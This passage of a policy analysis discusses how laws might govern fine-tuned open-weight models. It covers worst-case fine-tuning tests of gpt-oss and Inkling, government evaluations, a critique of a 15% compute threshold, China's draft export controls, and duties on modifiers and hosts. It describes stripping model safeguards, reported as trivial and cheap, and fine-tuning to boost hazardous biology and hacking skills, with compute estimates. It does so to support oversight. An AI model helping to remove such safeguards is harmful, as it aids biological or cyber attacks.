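A test like this can show that a model is dangerous, but it can't rule out that someone will make it dangerous later. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. They also think that further pre-training on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more than reinforcement learning. They had some reason to doubt that this would be easy, because the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way.

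Since OpenAI can't recall the weights, its conclusion has to hold up against methods invented later. A test of DeepSeek-V3's base model using only older fine-tuning methods would probably have missed most of what R1-Zero gained from reinforcement learning. A jump of that size seems less likely for gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. But better training data and tools could help an attacker, and if computing gets cheaper, the same budget will buy a longer run.

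By contrast, time strengthens OpenAI's other conclusion, that gpt-oss added little to what was already available. As developers publish stronger open models, attackers have less reason to choose gpt-oss, so its release could matter less even if the model turned out to be more dangerous than OpenAI thought.

### Comparing a release with models already available

Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the competing open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This probably led them to overstate how much risk gpt-oss added, which is an error on the side of caution.

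A more serious problem with the comparison is that small increases add up when every developer relies on it. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a dangerous task, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. The study warns about this and recommends that developers also consider a model's absolute risk, as OpenAI did by comparing gpt-oss with its High capability threshold.

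The best open models have since become much better at hacking. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4% on it, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later scored 32%, according to a separate CAISI assessment. A developer using Kimi K3 as the baseline could release a considerably more capable model than a developer using GLM-5.2, and still describe the added risk as small.

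### Who has repeated the test

The closest equivalent from 2026 is a test of Inkling, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of the model's worst-case capabilities, along with the company's other safety tests and work by four outside organizations. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests, but it doesn't describe training the model to become better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

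Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is a weaker claim than OpenAI's because it doesn't measure Inkling against a fixed level like High. The company accepts that such a finding is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It sells a fine-tuning service, so it has relevant expertise and a commercial interest in open models.

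Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters for Inkling, of which 41 billion are active. By the 4ND rule, a 10-million-token adapter run on Inkling would take about 1.6×10^18 FLOP, less than the same run on Base A. But running Inkling at its standard precision takes at least two terabytes of chip memory, which 16 Nvidia H200 chips could supply. For models this large, the difficulty of getting the hardware may deter an amateur more than the number of operations.

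Government testers have mainly measured what several of the most capable open models can do as released. CAISI says it tested no version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in safeguards removed. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they cover only what someone can achieve through prompts. Z.ai had reported no results for cyber capabilities or safeguards.

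The lack of a test of GLM-5.2 without refusals may not matter much for cyberattacks. The model never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check, so refusals were probably not hiding much capability there. CAISI's biology results are harder to interpret because they record whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI's tests also don't measure how much specialist training would improve either ability.

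CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly evaluated Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot released the weights afterward. TechInformed reports that the agencies ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier in general capability. These published results don't measure what an attacker could add by fine-tuning. They also don't show whether Moonshot or DeepSeek ran its own worst-case test, or whether Meta ran one for Muse Glimmer or OpenAI for later gpt-oss models.

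In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, the biologist Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step toward a biological attack, and that the risk across the whole process is very hard to test. OpenAI's biology scores have the same limitation, since answering a question about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out.

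AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that leaving dangerous data out of a protein model's training was effective, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Protein models are much smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so they are far easier for a government laboratory to modify and test, and also easier for an attacker to modify.

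## The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15% of training compute

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning toward a compute threshold only if it uses more than 15% of the compute that trained the original model. They made the proposal while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, to stop developers from building a powerful model in stages that each stay under the threshold. The rule might work against a company doing this on a large scale, but it would do nothing about a small adapter. The 10-million-token run on Base A would need about 340,000 times as much compute to reach 15%. The scaling law behind the 15% figure also doesn't support it.

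### Disguised retraining and ordinary fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has trained a model with just under 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold, and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold and trigger reporting duties. The developer could instead continue training the old model on general-purpose data, using fewer than 10^26 additional operations. If the threshold applies to each stage separately, neither stage exceeds it, even if the two together do.

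A cumulative count, like the EU's, would close this loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos think it would also cover too much, including the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. They also doubt that any regulator could track all the models, since Hugging Face listed over a million at the end of 2024, more than 80,000 of them modified versions of Llama. They therefore want to separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining", and to set the threshold at the smallest amount of compute that gives a model new general abilities. Once a developer's fine-tuning passed that threshold, all of it would count, whether it was done in one run or several.

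The rule would leave a small gap. A model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.3×10^25 would total 1.12×10^26, but the fine-tuning wouldn't count because it would be only 13% of the original compute. That gap seems tolerable in exchange for leaving small projects alone.

One of the paper's examples overstates what the rule would catch. It puts models trained with 1.5×10^25 operations within the scope of the American 10^26 threshold once the 15% line applies. Adding 15% to such a model's compute brings the total to only 1.7×10^25. The model would need another 8.5×10^25 operations, nearly six times its original compute, to reach the threshold.

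The order is no longer in force, but a legislature could still adopt the proposal. In California it would loosen the law, because SB 53 already counts all the fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. The proposal also barely addresses base models that already exceed the threshold. Excluding an adapter's compute doesn't bring Base C's total below 10^26, so a law would still have to specify whether the person who trained the adapter has any obligations. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adding a duty to report once fine-tuning passes 15%, which implies that someone below that level would have no obligations.

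### How they arrive at 15%

The derivation starts from the Chinchilla experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues. Pistillo and Villalobos put the standard deviation of the test loss in those experiments at about 1%. To be 95% confident that extra training has improved a model, they therefore look for a fall in loss of about 2%. They then assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and solve for the compute that gives 98% of the original loss:

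0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The derivation applies its exponent to the whole loss, but the exponent describes only the part that training can reduce. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the loss includes a constant, 1.69, which no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. Only the rest shrinks as parameters and data grow. The formula's exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, combine to give 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15 for compute, which is presumably the source of the derivation's exponent.

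The difference is large. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

A 2% fall in that total is 0.0387, and all of it has to come out of the 0.2467 that training can reduce. That part must therefore shrink to 0.2080, or 84.3% of its old value:

0.843^(−1/0.15) ≈ 3.1

So a 2% fall in total loss takes about three times the compute, an increase of about 210% instead of 14.4%.

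Even this calculation assumes that the developer enlarges the model as well as the dataset. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the number of parameters, so only the data term can fall. The table shows the same formula's results for that case (all figures are calculated).

| Model and what grows | Total compute for a 2% fall in loss | Extra compute, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own calculation | 1.14 times | 14.4% |
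| Chinchilla, parameters and data together | 3.1 times | 210% |
| Chinchilla, data only | 2.6 times | 160% |
| Base A, data only | 8 times | 700% |

Base A needs so much more because its developer has already trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and each further token helps less. (That last row stretches the formula well beyond the models it was fitted to, so it is only a rough guide.)

Training Chinchilla on 15% more data would lower its total loss by about 0.3%, well within the 1% variation that the derivation treats as noise. So by the paper's own standard, nobody could tell from the loss that a model had received 15% more training.

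Correcting the mistake would weaken the proposal, since a threshold of 160% or 700% would cover hardly any fine-tuning. The 15% figure is easier to defend as a practical compromise. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that 15% of a $100 million training run is $15 million, which only a large organization can pay. For Base A, the threshold would be about $950,000 at the price used earlier, which would cover some smaller companies but still no students.

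### Large gains for much less than 15%

A fall in test loss is a poor measure of the improvement most modifiers want. Test loss averages a model's errors over many kinds of text, but someone who trains an adapter usually wants the model to improve at one task. A model can get much better at chemistry problems while its average error on web pages stays the same or rises.

Pistillo and Villalobos accept that fine-tuning can matter a lot for narrow tasks. They base their case on the claim that it rarely changes a model's general abilities, citing research that found it mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. That might be enough for a rule about models in general, but many of the dangers these laws name, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, involve narrow skills.

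The paper's own evidence includes big improvements from fine-tuning below the 15% threshold. A chart plots three families of models before and after fine-tuning, including Minerva, which Google trained on mathematics. In every case, the fine-tuning took less than 10% of the training compute. A footnote also quotes a report by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on UL2R, a method that continues training with a different mix of objectives. UL2R can drastically improve performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. On Base A, that would be between 1/150 and 1/15 of the threshold.

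The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gains in mathematics took at most about 2.4% of the base model's pre-training compute, so it would not have counted under the 15% rule.

A modifier would have to train an adapter on about 3.4 trillion tokens to reach 15% on Base A. That is less than half of what the EU's one-third rule would require, but still far more than an adapter could usefully learn from. Regulators could lower the percentage, but they would have to set it at about 0.00004% to cover the 10-million-token run. A threshold that low would also cover most of the 80,000 Llama derivatives that the proposal was meant to exempt, so no percentage can cover this adapter and still exempt ordinary fine-tuning.

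### Distillation, expansion and inference

The same paper proposes adjustments for three other ways to get more ability from less training compute. Two of these adjustments could also cover adapters that the 15% rule misses, though perhaps by accident.

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher", with two related methods from reinforcement learning. They estimate that reusing a model in these ways can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten. They suggest that a law could either cover any student whose teacher is over the threshold or lower the threshold tenfold for students, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first option would also address the case of a company that trains a huge model, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model taught by it.

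The tenfold estimate looks high. It is based partly on students that are much smaller than their teachers, such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. A smaller student saves compute only to the extent that it matches the teacher's abilities, and the paper's chart comparing models of equal performance shows a 60% saving, or a factor of 2.5.

If training on a stronger model's answers counts as distillation, the 10-million-token adapter could make Base A subject to the lower European threshold of 10^24 operations, because Base A was trained with 6.3×10^24. The adapted model would then have the duties of a systemic-risk model. Those duties would apply to a dangerous adapter, but also to one that taught Base A to write polite emails in the style of a better chatbot, so the burden that the 15% rule was supposed to avoid would return. Pistillo and Villalobos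 expect enforcement to be manageable because fewer than 40 organizations had trained models above 10^24 operations, but that number leaves out people who distill into a model that someone else has trained. They do note that the methods are cheap enough for the number to grow, and that a team of six built Orca.

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and training the larger result. Published experiments found savings of 20% to 76%, so the paper suggests thresholds of 5×10^25 and 5×10^24 for expanded models, or 2×10^25 and 2×10^24 to be cautious. Taken literally, "adding parameters and training them" also describes an unmerged adapter, which would put Base A over the European version. This can't be the intention, because the savings come from experiments that expanded small models into considerably larger ones.

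Inference compute is what a model uses to answer a request. Letting a model make many attempts and choosing the best can substitute for training. By the estimates Pistillo and Villalobos use, 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request is equivalent to about 100 times the training compute. The substitution extends further in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the inference compute is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. They would add the equivalent training compute to a model's total.

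By that calculation, anyone who uses 1,000 times the normal compute on each of Base A's answers is running a model equivalent to 6.3×10^26 operations, which is over every threshold. A model's legal status would then change with its settings, which the user of an open-weight model chooses for each request and the developer can't know. The paper concedes that enforcement would be difficult, at least for mathematics and programming, where models with far less training compute would also need monitoring. It also notes that the cost of that much compute per answer may deter companies from using it to avoid a threshold.

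### China's proposal and its ranking test

China has proposed a rule that puts a measure of capability next to compute and parameters. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export controls. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a license to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if any one of three conditions applies:

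- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The consultation closed on November 15. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the measure as a proposal. A temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

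The compute threshold currently covers no models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's estimates. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test suits Chinese developers' mixture-of-experts models, which take relatively little training compute for their size. A developer can avoid the test by building a slightly smaller model, and merging an adapter doesn't change the parameter count.

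An adapter could, however, trigger the ranking test. If a Chinese company fine-tuned Base A until it was among the ten best models in the world at some specialized task, the model could need an export license despite being far below the other two thresholds. ChinaTalk notes that the draft names no ranking body, that existing rankings often disagree, and that a high place on a single measure, even popularity, might be enough. A company would struggle to know in advance whether the rule applied to it. The test would also probably miss a model trained to write malware, since its developer is unlikely to enter it in a public ranking.

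Other triggers depend on the training data. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then offered as a service. It would require a license for those trained on "important data", a broader category whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents the important-data and size tests as one combined condition. Akin and ChinaTalk treat them as separate, which fits the detailed account in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm JT&N.

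JT&N also describes an exception to the important-data test that is relevant to small fine-tuning runs. A model is exempt if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data it used, that important data has not substantially improved the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the developer has taken security measures, and the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers. Ten million tokens would be less than a millionth of Base A's training data, so an adapter trained on that many would easily meet the first condition if the share is measured against all of Base A's data. The adapted model could still fall under the rule by failing the second condition. This is a sensible way to write a threshold because it considers the data's effect as well as its quantity, though someone still has to measure the effect.

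The draft does much less about open weights. Its controls exclude technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licenses for open-source releases. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says these licenses would let exports proceed upon registration. The ministry counts something as an export if restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, according to its answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). By that test, someone in Paris who downloads Kimi K3 and trains away its refusals exports nothing from China. The draft would also ban exports of some AI technology for generating malicious code, regardless of the compute used, but that rule too applies to exporters.

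### Testing the modified model

Testing an adapted model is a direct way to find out whether the adapter has made it dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers requiring some modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and to report risks and incidents. The paper's definition of a downstream developer includes people who build software around a model without changing its weights, so such requirements could also cover changes that use no training compute.

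A simple automated test need not cost much. If Base A wrote 10,000 tokens on each of 1,000 questions, the test would take 1.4×10^18 operations, half as many as the adapter run (arithmetic). Tests that need human experts cost far more, and they are often the tests that matter for biology.

The harder problem is that a law would need a criterion for deciding who must take the test. If that criterion is compute, the original problem returns. If the law covers everyone who modifies a model, the group is enormous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organizations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to recognize a new risk, especially if they don't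 have the weights and can reach the model only through a company's online service.

The duty could be limited to people who publish or sell modified versions of highly capable models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung think changes to these models are more likely to create unacceptable risks, though they accept that a large enough improvement to a weaker model could too. The duty would cover a company that removes Base B's refusals and sells the result. It would not cover Base A, and people who intend harm would not volunteer for the test.

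### Making the original developer responsible

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung expect that rules on original developers will have to deal with later modifications. These developers are few and usually well funded. A law could require them to build in certain safeguards or limit the changes customers can make.

Limits on customers work only while the developer holds the model. For published weights, the developer's duty is mostly to estimate before release what a capable modifier could achieve, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. This covers adapters without anyone having to find the people who train them. It also works even when an adapter takes little compute to train, because the developer can train one itself and measure the outcome.

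Like the gpt-oss test, it is limited because someone may later invent a better method. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung add that if the developer's precautions fail, a regulator with no authority over modifiers has nobody to act against. Developers might also restrict harmless modifications or, as opponents of SB 1047 warned, stop publishing weights.

A compute threshold is more useful here than it is for modifiers, since it only has to select the developers who must run the test. A threshold of 10^25 operations would miss Base A, but lowering it to 10^24 would include that model. By the count in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the lower threshold would have covered fewer than 40 organizations at the end of 2024. It would cover more now, but still far fewer than the number of people who fine-tune those organizations' models. Each organization would have to pay for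 a worst-case test of a model that may turn out to be harmless. That would be a significant expense for a small laboratory, and testing like OpenAI's, at a few million dollars, would be out of proportion for many of them.

### Duties on the sites that host models

Most modified models reach other people through a few websites. These sites could ask uploaders which model they started from and whether they removed its safeguards, run a quick test of refusals, and take down versions that fail, all without knowing how much compute anyone had used. Gomes lists registries that record a model's origin among the possible safeguards, along with liability for platforms that host deployments without a verified hardware record of where and how they run. The liability proposal depends on chips and reporting systems that are not yet in general use.

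Hosts can see what people upload, so they are better placed than a regulator looking for individual training runs. But they would have a lot to check, since Gomes puts the number of public models on Hugging Face at over two million in 2025. A test for missing refusals would also flag defensive tools, and a test for dangerous skills would take too much work for a host to run on every file.

The larger difficulty is that people can avoid the hosts these rules cover. They can easily share an adapter file privately or put it on a site in another country. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, without the monitoring that a cloud service makes possible. Rules for hosts would probably reduce casual access to altered models, but they would do little against someone who trains an adapter and keeps it private.

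### Leaving it to liability law

Governments could also add no new duties and let courts decide who pays when a modified model causes harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung consider clarifying how tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, applies to modifiers, perhaps with voluntary guidance on good practice. This keeps regulation narrow. A court could decide whether a modifier was careless regardless of whether the training run took 10^16 or 10^24 operations, and a business that expects to be sued has a reason to test its model first.

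It is hard to prove that a modified model caused harm. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm, and suggest that the difficulty of showing a direct causal link may be one reason. A victim of a cyberattack would have to prove that a model helped, identify the copy and who altered it, and show that the original would have refused. This may be impossible if the copy was uploaded anonymously. The threat of damages is also weakest for the worst harms, because even a modifier whom the court can identify could never pay for an attack that killed thousands of people.

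Criminal law can apply earlier if it prohibits the model itself. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung cite a British bill that would make it an offense to possess or supply AI models optimized to create child sexual abuse material. Such a rule depends on what someone has trained the model to do, so it applies equally to a tiny adapter and a large training run. It works best where the purpose is obvious and never legitimate. A model that is good at finding software flaws is much harder to classify, because defenders also want such models.
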